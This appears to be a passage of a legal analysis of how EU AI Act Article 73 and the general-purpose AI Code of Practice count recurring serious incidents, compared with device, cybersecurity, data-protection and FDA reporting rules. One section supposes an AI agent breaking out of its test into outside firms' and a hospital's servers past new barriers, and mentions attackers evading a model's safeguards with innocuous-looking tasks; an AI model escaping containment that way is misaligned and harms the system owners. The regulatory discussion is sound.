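The longer period fits the wording better. "Reporting timelines" is the heading of the whole measure, which covers initial reports, updates and final reports. "Report(s)" also suggests that the provider may make the addition in a later report. If only the initial period counted, C would need a separate series of reports even though the provider was already updating the AI Office on the same fault.

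On either meaning, E needs a new initial report because the reports on A have ended, even though the provider has known the cause since January. For recurrences this late, the Code comes very close to the separate-incident reading.

The deadline is harder to determine for a recurrence that is included in A's reports. The provider must respect the timelines "for the first serious incident". This could mean that A's timelines replace those of the later incidents, or only that the provider may not delay its report on A to add B, while B keeps its own deadline.

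If A's timelines replaced the others, a more serious recurrence could be reported far too late. Suppose C had died a week later, and the provider had learned of the death on 10 March, two days after sending an update. The next update would have been due on 5 April, but the retraining on 1 April resolved the incident, so the provider would not have had to send it. The AI Office might not hear of C's death until the final report on 31 May, 82 days after the provider learned of it. If the death were treated as a separate incident, the provider would have had ten days to report it.

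Counting only the initial period would reduce this problem but not remove it. If the provider learned of a death on 26 January, a separate report would be due by 5 February, but A's initial report isn't due until 9 February.

Each later incident should therefore keep its own time limit. The sentence allows the provider to "include" incidents in existing reports, which is more about where to describe them than when. Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay, and an 82-day wait after a death is hard to reconcile with that. On this interpretation, the provider would send an extra update on B by 24 February, which Measure 9.3 allows because four weeks is only the maximum gap between reports. It could include C in the update of 8 March. To include D in the final report, it would have to send that report by 25 May.

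This still gives the reference to A's timelines an effect, though one could object that the effect is small. Without the reference, a provider might hold back its report on A because it expected to hear about B.

The AI Office could settle the question by including a rule on repeated incidents in guidelines or a reporting template for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues, so the rule would take precedence over an interpretation based on the wording alone.

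### When an incident counts as resolved

The glossary defines a resolved incident as one for which the provider has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks related to it. Under this definition, an incident can be resolved even if the failure continues. In the example, the provider resolved A's case by retraining the model on 1 April, even though the model misjudged D's call in May.

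A provider can know the date on which it adopts a measure, which is a good reason to follow the Code's wording. One could argue instead that the failed retraining mitigated nothing, so A's case was never resolved. But the provider would then have missed the updates due on 5 April and 3 May, with no way of knowing at the time that they were due. When the provider learns of D, it has a new, unresolved incident and must start sending updates again.

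The definition is weaker for faults that are serious but not systemic. Systemic risks are, roughly, risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect society or the EU market on a large scale. Bad ambulance dispatch for one dialect may not be such a risk. The provider could assess it, conclude that it is not systemic, and claim that nothing remains to be mitigated. If the patient has died, the provider cannot rectify the harm either. A's or C's case could then count as resolved even though the model still misjudges the dialect.

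The provider would still have to report. Once the incident is resolved, the final report is due within 60 days, and any recurrence after that needs a new initial report. While the incident is unresolved, the provider can add new cases to the same reports, but has to send them every four weeks.

### Causes, patterns and near misses

Under Measure 9.2, the provider should also give a root cause analysis, including a description of the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. It should also report any pattern it has found in its monitoring after release that it can reasonably connect to the incident. The initial report does not have to include either of these.

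The AI Office would be able to tell from the root cause analysis whether the provider was right to combine A and B. If A's call failed because of the dialect and B's because a user had deliberately manipulated the input, the two cases would need different repairs, even if the injuries were similar. The initial reports might not show that the causes were different.

Patterns may include data on near misses, which the glossary defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If dispatchers had caught 50 badly ranked dialect calls in time, the model's provider would not have to report them separately, but it would have to include them in its reports on A if its monitoring had revealed the pattern. Article 73 does not require this information.

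The duty applies only when there is a serious incident to report, so if dispatchers had caught every error, it would not have required the provider to report the near misses. The information may also arrive late. A provider that resolved A's case on 10 February, the day after its initial report, would owe no updates and could wait until 10 April to describe the pattern.

In a recital to the chapter, Samwald and colleagues support keeping records before anything goes wrong, because information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears of the harm. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. If D suffered harm three years after A, the provider should still have the earlier records to compare.

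### How the sentence entered the Code

The sentence was not in the 2024 drafts. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the first three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had no rule on similar incidents and no time limits in days. The acceptable delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the authorities or others could respond to it.

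In that draft, signatories also agreed not to treat their reports as "finalised documents" and to keep adding evidence to them. A signatory could perhaps have added B and C to such a report without special permission. The draft encouraged signatories to report near misses but did not require it.

The drafters must have added the sentence on similar incidents later, in either the third draft or the final text of July 2025. The chairs explained in their introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had dropped performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* also lists more precise reporting mechanisms among that draft's changes. The drafters may have added the sentence because fixed deadlines and regular updates would have made separate reports more of a burden.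 But this is a guess, because Commitment 9 in the final text has no notes explaining the changes, unlike the second draft.

### AI agents that reach outside systems

Incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks on their own, show why it matters which incidents count as similar. The Code can cover an event like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which happened during an internal evaluation, because Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. The five-day reporting limit for cybersecurity breaches would apply.

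A company can make a disclosure to the AI Office without following the stages in Measure 9.3, so the disclosure that Bastians and Herbosch describe is not evidence of how OpenAI would count repeated breaches.

Suppose another company's model gets into an outside firm's servers during a test, and the company finds out on 1 July. It sends its initial report by 6 July and strengthens the isolation of its tests on 10 July, which resolves the incident. The final report is due by 8 September. On 12 August, during a different test, the model gets into a hospital's servers, and the company finds out the same day.

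The two breaches look similar because in both the model left its test and entered someone else's system. But their causes would be quite different if a staff member had accidentally left the outside firm's servers within reach in July, while in August the model got past the new barriers by itself. The August breach would also show that the July repair was inadequate. The word "similar" is probably broad enough to let the company combine the breaches, but the AI Office would need to know about the second one quickly. The deadline for reporting the August breach on its own is 17 August. If the July incident's timelines applied instead, the report might not arrive until 8 September, about three weeks later.

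A combined report would also sometimes be more informative than separate ones. Suppose a group attacked ten companies in one month by giving an AI model innocuous-looking tasks, as in the Claude case that Fernández Ashman and colleagues discuss. Each intrusion could be a separate breach, but the attackers and their way around the safeguards would be the same. A single report would make it easier for officials to see that the intrusions belonged to one campaign, which they might miss in ten separate reports.

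### Whether the rule carries over to Article 73

The Code does not change the ranker provider's obligations under Article 73. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models, not AI systems. Under Measure 9.1, signatories should tell the companies that build on their models how to report incidents, but "without prejudice to" those companies' own obligations under Article 73. If the model's provider adds B's case to its reports on A, that does not replace the ranker provider's own report.

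This remains true if one company developed both the model and the ranker. It might have to report to the AI Office under both Article 55 and Article 73. An update on B under Measure 9.3 would give the AI Office most of the facts, but it would fulfil the Article 73 duty only if it also met that article's requirements. The company could reasonably ask whether the AI Office would accept one document for both reports.

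Even for models, the Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Someone could therefore object that a signatory that reported C's death after 82 days had breached Article 55, even if it had followed the wording of Measure 9.3.

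A provider could still argue from the Code by analogy. Its definition of a serious incident is largely the same as the Act's, and its time limits are similar. If developers of the most powerful models may combine similar incidents, it seems unreasonable to forbid a small company that sells software to ambulance services from doing the same.

The Code's drafters thought it necessary to write a sentence allowing bundling, but this is a rather weak argument for the opposite view, that bundling needs express permission. Independent experts wrote the sentence in 2025, a year after the legislature had adopted Article 73, so it cannot show what the legislature meant by leaving such a rule out. The legislature added nothing similar when it amended the Act in July 2026, but those amendments mainly postponed duties and reorganised supervision, and the legislature may never have considered the point.

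The analogy works for the form of the report but not for the deadline. A market surveillance authority could accept one report covering B and C if it arrived in time for both. But the authority could not rely on a voluntary code for a different group of companies to let the provider report C's death after the ten days in Article 73(4), because that would require a change in the law.

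## How other reporting laws count repeated failures with one cause

Unlike Article 73, EU medical device law lets a manufacturer report similar serious incidents with a known cause in periodic summaries if an authority agrees. EU cybersecurity and finance rules add up incidents that are too small to report individually until the total becomes reportable. Neither approach counts several reportable incidents as one just because they share a cause.

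### Periodic summary reports for medical devices

Article 87(9) of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, allows a manufacturer to use periodic summary reports for similar serious incidents with the same device or type of device. The manufacturer must have found the root cause or taken corrective action in the field, such as a recall, or the incidents must be "common and well documented". The competent authority must also have agreed to the format, content and frequency of the reports.

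If the emergency-call ranker were a medical device, the manufacturer could have asked to report later cases in summary once it found the cause on 25 January 2028. Unless the authority agreed very quickly, the manufacturer would still have had to report B individually in February. If the two had agreed on quarterly reports by March, the manufacturer could have waited until the end of that month to report C's death. Article 87(9) does not exclude deaths from summary reporting, though an authority could refuse to include them.

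The wording of Article 87(9) also suggests that incidents remain separate even when they share a known cause. It refers to "similar serious incidents" even where the manufacturer has identified the root cause, and the summaries it allows replace "individual serious incident reports". Each incident therefore needs its own report unless the authority agrees to a summary. Because Article 73 borrows so much from Article 87, this is a fairly good reason to count B and C separately under the AI Act too.

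One argument for counting a single incident is that devices are usually physical objects. If 500 pacemakers share a design flaw, 500 objects fail separately, whereas a single ranker may have one fault that never stops. But device law also covers software, and Article 87(9) expressly allows for several incidents with "the same device", although that phrase may mean a product model rather than a single unit.

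Because the authority must agree, it has some control over the manufacturer's diagnosis. It could, for instance, insist on a separate report for each failure of an updated device. That would be wise, because Article 87(9) also allows summaries after corrective action, and incidents after a repair may show that the repair failed.

The EU's electronic system automatically sends an individual report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, but it sends a summary only to the authorities that agreed to it and to the authority in the manufacturer's home country. If C had died in Bavaria and only Austria had agreed to summaries from an Austrian manufacturer, the German authority would have had to look the case up.

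### Expected side-effects and trend reports

Article 87(1) exempts expected side-effects from individual reporting if the manufacturer has clearly documented them in the product information, quantified them in the technical documentation and made them subject to trend reporting. This exemption is much narrower than the documented-failure reading it resembles. Device law's definition of an incident, which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidance, lists malfunctions and undesirable side-effects separately. A rash under an electrode that works properly is a side-effect, while an electrode that stops recording has malfunctioned. A misranked stroke call is more like a malfunction, so the exemption would not cover it.

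The sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) is closer to the ranker's situation, because a blood test that misses 3% of infections is a lot like a ranker that misranks 3% of stroke calls. It has a similar exemption for "expected erroneous results", and *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) lists these among the matters that manufacturers must review for trends. The exemption is the best precedent in EU law for the documented-failure reading. But the legislature wrote it expressly and made trend reporting a condition of it, and Article 73 has no such exemption or condition.

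The authority can also reject a device manufacturer's claim that the exemption applies. If a hospital or patient reports a suspected serious incident to the authority, and the manufacturer thinks it was an expected side-effect, the manufacturer must explain why. If the authority disagrees, it can require a full report.

Under Article 88, manufacturers must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable risks. They compare the observed figures with the frequency given in their documentation, using a method they set out in advance.

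A rule like this for the ranker would probably have missed the dialect fault. Suppose the ranker handles 1,000 stroke calls a month and the documentation gives an error rate of 3%, or about 30 calls. At the usual 5% significance level, the manufacturer would need to find at least 40 misranked calls in a month for the increase to be significant. If the ranker misjudges 10 of 50 dialect calls and 20 of the other 950 each month, the total stays at 30. Trend reporting detects changes in the error rate, and the dialect fault caused no change because it was there from the first day.

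### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation would leave the rule on periodic summary reports in Article 87(9) unchanged. It would slightly reword the exemption to cover "expected undesirable side-effects". It would also drop the condition in Article 88 that an increase must involve unacceptable risks, so manufacturers would have to report more trends.

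The biggest change for recurrences would extend the general time limit from 15 days to 30. The shorter limits for deaths and public health threats would stay the same. If the ranker were a device, the latest reporting date for B would move from 24 February 2028 to 10 March. The report would usually still be due much sooner when the cause is known.

None of this is law yet. According to the Council of the European Union's 5 June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), national delegations broadly support the changes to incident reporting, but several see gaps and worry about the combined effect of so much simplification. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

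### Small incidents that add up

EU cybersecurity law has an explicit test for recurrence. Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies to cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces, social networks and similar businesses. It treats minor incidents as one significant incident if they occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together cause direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

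For example, if a large cloud company loses €300,000 in an outage in January and another €300,000 in April because of the same faulty switch, it has to report the two outages together, even though neither loss is large enough on its own to require a report. If the second outage had happened in September, or had a different cause, the rule would not apply.

Financial companies have a broader version. Article 8(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) uses the same six-month period and test of cause, but it considers all the criteria for a major incident, not only money. Suppose a bug twice shuts down the payment app of a bank with a million clients. Each outage lasts 90 minutes and prevents 60,000 clients from paying, with different clients affected each time. Neither outage reaches the thresholds of two hours of downtime and 10% of clients, but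 together they pass both, with three hours and 12%, so the bank has one major incident to report.

Banks must check for recurring incidents every month, although the smallest companies are exempt. The European Union's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), an article of the rules on how to report, requires banks to provide the information in aggregated form. The EU's reporting template is also designed to accommodate recurring incidents, unlike the Commission's draft template for Article 73 of the AI Act.

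Both rules apply only to incidents that are not reportable individually. Two outages that each cost the cloud company €600,000 are two significant incidents, even if the same switch caused both. Under cybersecurity law, an incident that causes, or could have caused, a death or considerable damage to someone's health is also significant by itself. These rules therefore do not support merging B and C. They suggest that repetition makes matters worse because, according to the recitals to both regulations, recurring incidents can indicate "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a company manages risk.

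Combining incidents that share a cause would suit infringements of fundamental rights better than deaths and injuries. The Commission's large-scale test already requires adding up unfair decisions, but it does not give a period or a number. A rule modelled on the financial rule could, for instance, combine all rejections with the same apparent cause within six months. AFME, which asked for objective criteria, represents firms that already have to count incidents this way.

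Some AI failures will come under these rules because Article 73(9) has an exclusion for providers with equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft applies this exclusion to credit scoring by financial companies and to AI systems in digital infrastructure. If a bank's credit-scoring system crashes repeatedly because of one bug, the financial rule will normally determine whether the crashes together count as a reportable incident.

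### Bundled data breaches and exploited vulnerabilities

Data protection law has no statutory rule on similar breaches, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addresses them in its Guidelines 9/2022. The Board considers each personal data breach, strictly speaking, reportable by itself. To limit the burden, though, a company may send one bundled notice for breaches that concern the same type of data, breached in the same way, over a fairly short time, even if their causes differ.

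If a clinic's software sends blood-test results to the wrong patients on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, the clinic can probably describe all three breaches in one notice. The Board accepts that a bundled notice may arrive after the normal limit of 72 hours from when the clinic learned of the first breach. But a second group of breaches a year later would need a new notice.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, comes closest to counting the fault instead of the harm. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is a weakness in the product, and it becomes reportable once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. If criminals use the same weakness against 50 customers, the manufacturer seems to have to file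 one set of reports on the vulnerability, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. It may also have to report any severe incidents among the attacks.

A vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act is only partly comparable to a malfunction under the AI Act. Both can last for months and harm many people, which a defender of the single-incident reading could cite. But an exploited vulnerability is reportable even if the attack did little damage, whereas a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to a listed harm. The Cyber Resilience Act also has a separate duty to report severe incidents, so reporting a vulnerability once does not cover every severe incident it makes possible.

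| Rule | How it treats repeats with one cause | Effect on the number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 87(9) | Separate serious incidents, in a periodic summary if the authority agrees | Fewer |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, Article 4 | Minor incidents can form one significant incident through their joint financial loss | More |
| Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, Article 8(2) | Minor incidents can form one major incident under any of the usual criteria | More |
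| Data protection guidelines | Separate breaches, in one bundled notice if they are similar and close together | Fewer |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | One exploited vulnerability, with separate reports on severe incidents | Fewer for the vulnerability |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No rule | Depends on the reading |

### What the AI Act's silence means

Article 73's drafters took several rules from the Medical Device Regulation: the causal trigger, the limits of 15 and 10 days, the two-stage reports and, almost word for word, the ban on altering a product before telling the authorities. They copied Article 87(6), on incomplete initial reports, but not Article 87(9), on summary reports, so one could infer that the omission was deliberate.

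Lawmakers may have seen less need for summaries under the AI Act because they could expect fewer reports than under device law. Device law also covers incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm, as the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023) explains, while the AI Act does not.

But the omission could easily have other explanations. Article 87(9) relies on a coordinating authority and an electronic system that device law sets up in separate articles, and Article 73 has no equivalent of either. Summaries also suit incidents that are already familiar, and in 2024 no authority had received any reports under the AI Act. Lawmakers may have thought it too early for such a rule, or may not have considered one at all. They also left out trend reports and the duty to report in cases of doubt, so they seem more likely to have wanted a short article than to have decided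 each point separately.

The opposite inference, that silence leaves a gap the Commission may fill, is somewhat circular. If B's injury is a separate serious incident, Article 73(1) already requires a report on it, so there is no gap. There is a gap only if it is not, which is what the argument for the single-incident reading was supposed to prove.

Individual reports are the default under both the AI Act and medical device law, but device law lets an authority agree to another arrangement. The AI Act's silence on such arrangements is weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted, but it leaves authorities without the power to agree to them.

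### How far guidance could go

The Commission cannot change Article 73 through guidance, but it could make recurrences much easier to report without relaxing any duty. It could accept one document for several incidents, as the Code of Practice allows for models, provided the document met every deadline. It could also add a field for earlier cases to the template, or create a short form on which providers would give only the new facts about a recurrence.

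The Commission could not introduce quarterly summaries for serious harm to health, because they would often arrive after the 15-day or 10-day deadline. Even weekly summaries would be doubtful where the cause is known. Suppose the provider sent one every Friday. It confirmed the probable link to B's injury on Thursday 10 February, so a report the next day would be soon enough. But it learned of C's death on Friday 3 March, perhaps an hour after sending that week's summary. The next summary, on 10 March, would meet the 10-day deadline but come a week after the provider first suspected its system. The Commission would have to read "immediately" quite loosely to allow that.

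In its data protection guidelines, the Board tolerates late bundled notices without an express rule. This may be a poor precedent for more generous treatment under the AI Act, because the General Data Protection Regulation is more flexible about deadlines. It requires notice within 72 hours "where feasible" and lets a company explain a delay. In Article 73(2) of the AI Act, the 15 days apply "in any event", and paragraph 4 does not provide for late reports on deaths either.

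In other fields, the Commission can adopt binding reporting rules, but for Article 73 of the AI Act it can only issue guidance. The rules that add up minor incidents are binding regulations that the legislature had empowered it to adopt. Article 91 of the Medical Device Regulation also allows it to adopt binding rules on periodic summary reports and their timing.

The Commission can address recurrence when it specifies how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws, which it has promised to do. It could recommend that authorities not pursue a provider that reports a harmless recurrence a few days late. A second injury is not harmless, even if its cause is already known. The recommendation would not bind a court, and the legislature would have to amend Article 73 before providers could file periodic summaries in place of individual reports.

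### Summary reporting in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a programme of summary reports on medical devices for about two decades. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, described how it began in KFF Health News' March 2019 investigation *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The agency was receiving thousands of reports a month, and about 15 people had to review them. Many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing".

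Under the Alternative Summary Reporting Program, a manufacturer could ask the FDA for an exemption from filing individual reports on well-known problems with a particular device. It would instead send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could check for new problems or sudden increases in known ones. The FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997) required, among other conditions, a baseline report on every device model the exemption covered. According to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019), the programme included deaths only in limited circumstances.

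The programme became much larger than the FDA had expected. In 1997, the agency estimated that it would save about 50,000 individual reports a year, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. In 2017, manufacturers submitted about 481,000 reports this way. The total is uncertain, as KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* gives 5.7 million incidents and MedTech Dive gives more than six million reports.

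Doctors could not see the spreadsheets. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was assisting with an operation when a surgical stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News later found that most of the reports were going to the hidden database, which received nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports in 2016, while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions.

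Breast implants were another large category. According to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, manufacturers had reported more than 350,000 apparent injuries in summary form. Even Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

Within months of the investigation, the agency announced that it would end the programme, and it did so in June 2019. Shuren, the head of its device centre, defended the original idea in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He said the FDA had granted 108 exemptions, often for problems already described in the product labelling, and that summaries had freed its staff to concentrate on new and less understood risks. The agency had begun to phase the programme out in 2017, when it required manufacturers to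 file a public companion report giving the total number of events each quarter. By 2019, only 13 manufacturers still had exemptions. The FDA revoked these and published the old data, which anyone can still download from the FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

The FDA replaced the old programme with the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, under which manufacturers can report certain malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that appear in MAUDE. It still grants individual exemptions, for example where a manufacturer learns of problems from a patient registry. According to FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices*, the agency publishes the releasable information, and the database has a field for the number of events in each report.

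The main problem for surgeons was that the FDA kept the summaries secret. It could have published the stapler spreadsheets every quarter, instead of eventually releasing them all at once, and the summaries would have saved its officials just as much time.

Combining injuries in one report can also mislead readers. In a related scheme for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries for the FDA. Anyone counting entries in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, would have seen one injury. A field for the number of events largely solves the counting problem, but a reader still learns less about each patient than from an individual report.

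It is less clear whether the summaries made the FDA itself less attentive. One of its officials, Lori Brown, found more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of summary data and published an article about them in 2004. Yet the agency began a review of stapler safety only after the 2019 investigation, and later tightened its regulation of the devices. The summaries may not explain the delay, because Brown also counted 112 stapler-related deaths between 1994 and 2001 that manufacturers had reported publicly, and those did not prompt such a review either.

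The American experience is therefore not a strong objection to summaries under Article 73. Reports under that article go to authorities, not to the public, so a second call centre would see neither an individual report on patient A nor a summary spreadsheet. Device law, by contrast, provides for health professionals and the public to have "appropriate levels of access" to its electronic system. If the Commission wants to keep others from searching an empty database, as Kwazneski did, it would do more good by getting warnings to other deployers than by insisting on separate reports.

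But the FDA's replacement programme does not help a provider that wants to report B and C in summary. The FDA now excludes deaths and serious injuries from its general summary programme, and every Article 73 report about harm to someone's health concerns a death or a serious injury.

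## What a provider must do about a known malfunction, and what it risks by staying silent

The provider of the emergency-call system would have to deal with the dialect fault even if patients B and C belonged to A's incident, or to no incident at all. Its duties to monitor, repair and warn depend on whether the system complies with the AI Act or endangers people, not on the number of serious incidents. The penalties for failing to report are less clear, because the Act's main list of fines leaves out Article 73.

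### Duties that do not depend on the count

Monitoring under Article 72 continues after the provider finds a cause. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the purpose of monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, and a failed repair creates such a need. The provider must also revise its risk assessment under Article 9. If it had expected misranked calls to cause one injury a year, two injuries in five weeks show that its estimate was too low.

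Under Article 20(1), a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Suppose the engineers found on 25 January 2028 that the training data contained too few dialect speakers. Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so the provider had reason to consider the system non-compliant from that day.

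If retraining takes a month, the provider has to act in the meantime. Switching off the ranker could harm other callers, because dispatchers might then answer calls in order of arrival. Having staff rank dialect calls by hand may be better, if they can recognise the dialect in time.

Article 20(2) also requires the provider to immediately investigate the causes and tell the authorities about the non-compliance and any corrective action if the system presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). Such a risk is, roughly, a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's intended use. A call centre with reason to suspect such a risk must inform the provider and the authority, and stop using the system.

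These duties limit what a provider could gain from the documented-failure reading. Declaring a 20% error rate for dialect speakers might mean that a misranked call was not a malfunction, but it would not make the danger acceptable. An authority can order measures under Article 82 even against a system that complies with the Act, if the system still presents a risk.

### Whether authorities still need repeat reports

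Article 20 somewhat weakens the case for separate reports. The Article 73 report on A went to Austria, so if patient C lived in Bavaria, the German authority would not have received it. But a notice under Article 20(2) goes to the authorities "competent for the high-risk AI system concerned", wherever the harm occurred. A Bavarian call centre used the ranker, so the German authority should probably have received that notice in January.

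However, that notice concerns the fault rather than the people it harms. Suppose the provider wrote in January that retraining would take two months. B's injury in February changes neither the non-compliance nor the planned correction, so Article 20(2) does not clearly require a second notice. If B were injured after the retraining, the injury would show that the danger remained, and the provider would have to warn the authorities again. Article 20 therefore requires a new notice more clearly after a failed repair than during a slow one, even though an injury during a slow repair might persuade an authority to order the ranker switched off.

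Authorities can also use repeat reports to check whether a repair worked. Suppose the fault has caused about one serious injury a month, at random times, and the provider retrains the system. If the retraining achieved nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of a month without an injury, but only a 5% chance of three such months in a row. Three months without a report would therefore be fairly good evidence that the retraining had worked, but only if the provider had to report every injury, including repeats.

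The system's logs would be better evidence. An authority can request them under Article 21 and see how the new version ranked hundreds of dialect calls, without waiting for another patient to be harmed. But the authority must give reasons for the request, and a report on B would give it one.

The logs may not last long either, since Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of only six months. A provider might therefore delete the log of A's call in July 2028, while the injuries were still occurring. Keeping the log would be safer, because the draft guidance treats changes to log files as a reason to inform the authority first.

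### Repairing the system without destroying evidence

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to take corrective action, but also to notify the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. These requirements can conflict. Retraining the ranker may save the next caller, but if the new version overwrites the old one, nobody can replay B's call through the software that misranked it.

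Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's draft applies the notice requirement to "any change" that could negatively affect an authority's assessment or other measures. This goes beyond the wording of Article 73(6), and a provider could argue that the notice rule covers only investigations and that a patch is a correction. But the broader reading fits the rule's purpose, because a patch can destroy as much evidence as an experiment can.

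Suppose the provider installs a retrained ranker on 21 February, after B's injury and before C's death. Paragraph 43 lists three factors for deciding whether a change requires notice.

| Factor in the draft | The patch of 21 February |
|---|---|
| Changes to components directly involved in the incident, including software updates | Met, because the ranker misjudged B's call |
| Changes affecting the availability of data for the investigation | Met if the provider overwrote the old training data |
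| Effect on the ability to reconstruct the events | Met if the provider did not keep the old model |

The provider should therefore inform the authority before installing the patch. It could do this by describing the planned update in its report on B. It must send that report immediately after finding a probable causal link on 10 February, and no later than 24 February. Leaving B for a later update to A's report would save little work, because the provider would still have to notify the authority about the patch.

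Neither the Act nor the draft makes the provider wait after giving notice. The provider could email the authority at 9:00 and install the patch at 9:05, which is good for callers but leaves officials no time to secure the evidence. Keeping a full copy of the old model, its settings, the training data and the call records would largely solve this problem, and arguably the patch would then no longer affect the evaluation. A careful provider would still give notice, because the first factor covers software updates without mentioning copies.

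The copy of the old version becomes more important when C dies on 3 March, because engineers can run C's call through both versions. If both rank it too low, the old fault has probably survived the retraining. If only the new version does, the retraining has probably introduced a new fault. Without the copy, the provider would struggle to show that C's case was a recurrence.

Article 73(6) may also have a gap. It applies "following the reporting of a serious incident", so, read literally, it would not stop a provider from patching the system before reporting. This gap would not help the provider here, because it had already reported A's case and the evidence about the same fault was still relevant. A provider that delayed its first report to make time for a patch would risk missing the deadline.

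### Fines for a missing report

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to slightly larger "small mid-caps". A company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million would probably qualify, so its maximum fine would be €3 million instead of €15 million.

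Article 73 is not on the list of provisions whose breach can lead to these fines, but Article 16 is. Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which requires procedures for reporting serious incidents "in accordance with Article 73".

This indirect route covers a provider with no reporting procedure, which plainly breaches Article 17, but it may not cover one with a good procedure that misses a single report. If the separate-incident reading is correct, a company manual that tells staff to close recurrences of a known fault as duplicates is contrary to Article 73, and the company has breached Article 17 before the first recurrence happens.

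A provider that leaves the fault in place can be fined more directly, because Article 16 expressly requires the corrective action described in Article 20. So can a call centre that fails to tell the provider about B, because Article 26 is on the list. Lawmakers probably did not intend to make the call centre's silence easier to punish than the provider's.

A provider that gives the authority a false answer risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99(5), again with the lower figure for smaller companies. This could happen if the authority asks in April about further injuries and the provider mentions B but not C. Article 99(5) covers only replies to requests, so it does not apply to a provider that nobody has asked.

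National law can set the penalty for failing to report a serious incident, because Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. A bill that Spain's government presented in March 2025 would make this failure a very serious offence, with fines of €7.5 million to €15 million or 2% to 3% of worldwide turnover. Parliament can still change the bill, which would not establish how to count recurrences. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 but left the detailed penalties to later government decrees.

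### When the AI Office is in charge

The AI Office would supervise a company that built the ranker on its own general-purpose model. The gap in Article 99(4) would not protect that company, because Article 75c of the amended EU rules lets the Office impose the same fines for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". Failing to report B could therefore lead directly to a fine. A competitor that bought its model from someone else might not be fined for the same omission, depending on national law.

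The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which add up each day until a company complies. They can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover, which is about €13,700 a day for the company with a turnover of €100 million. (The wording could also mean 5% of annual turnover per day, but that would be absurd.) The Office can use these payments to enforce measures such as an information request, an inspection or an ordered repair. A late report does not trigger them automatically, because the Office would first have to discover the omission and adopt a decision.

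The company could instead offer commitments, such as retesting the ranker on dialect calls every month and sending the AI Office the results. If the Office made the commitments binding, it could reopen the case if the company broke them. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, which would help preserve the old ranker before a patch. It publishes its decisions with the company's name, so another call centre might learn of the fault from them.

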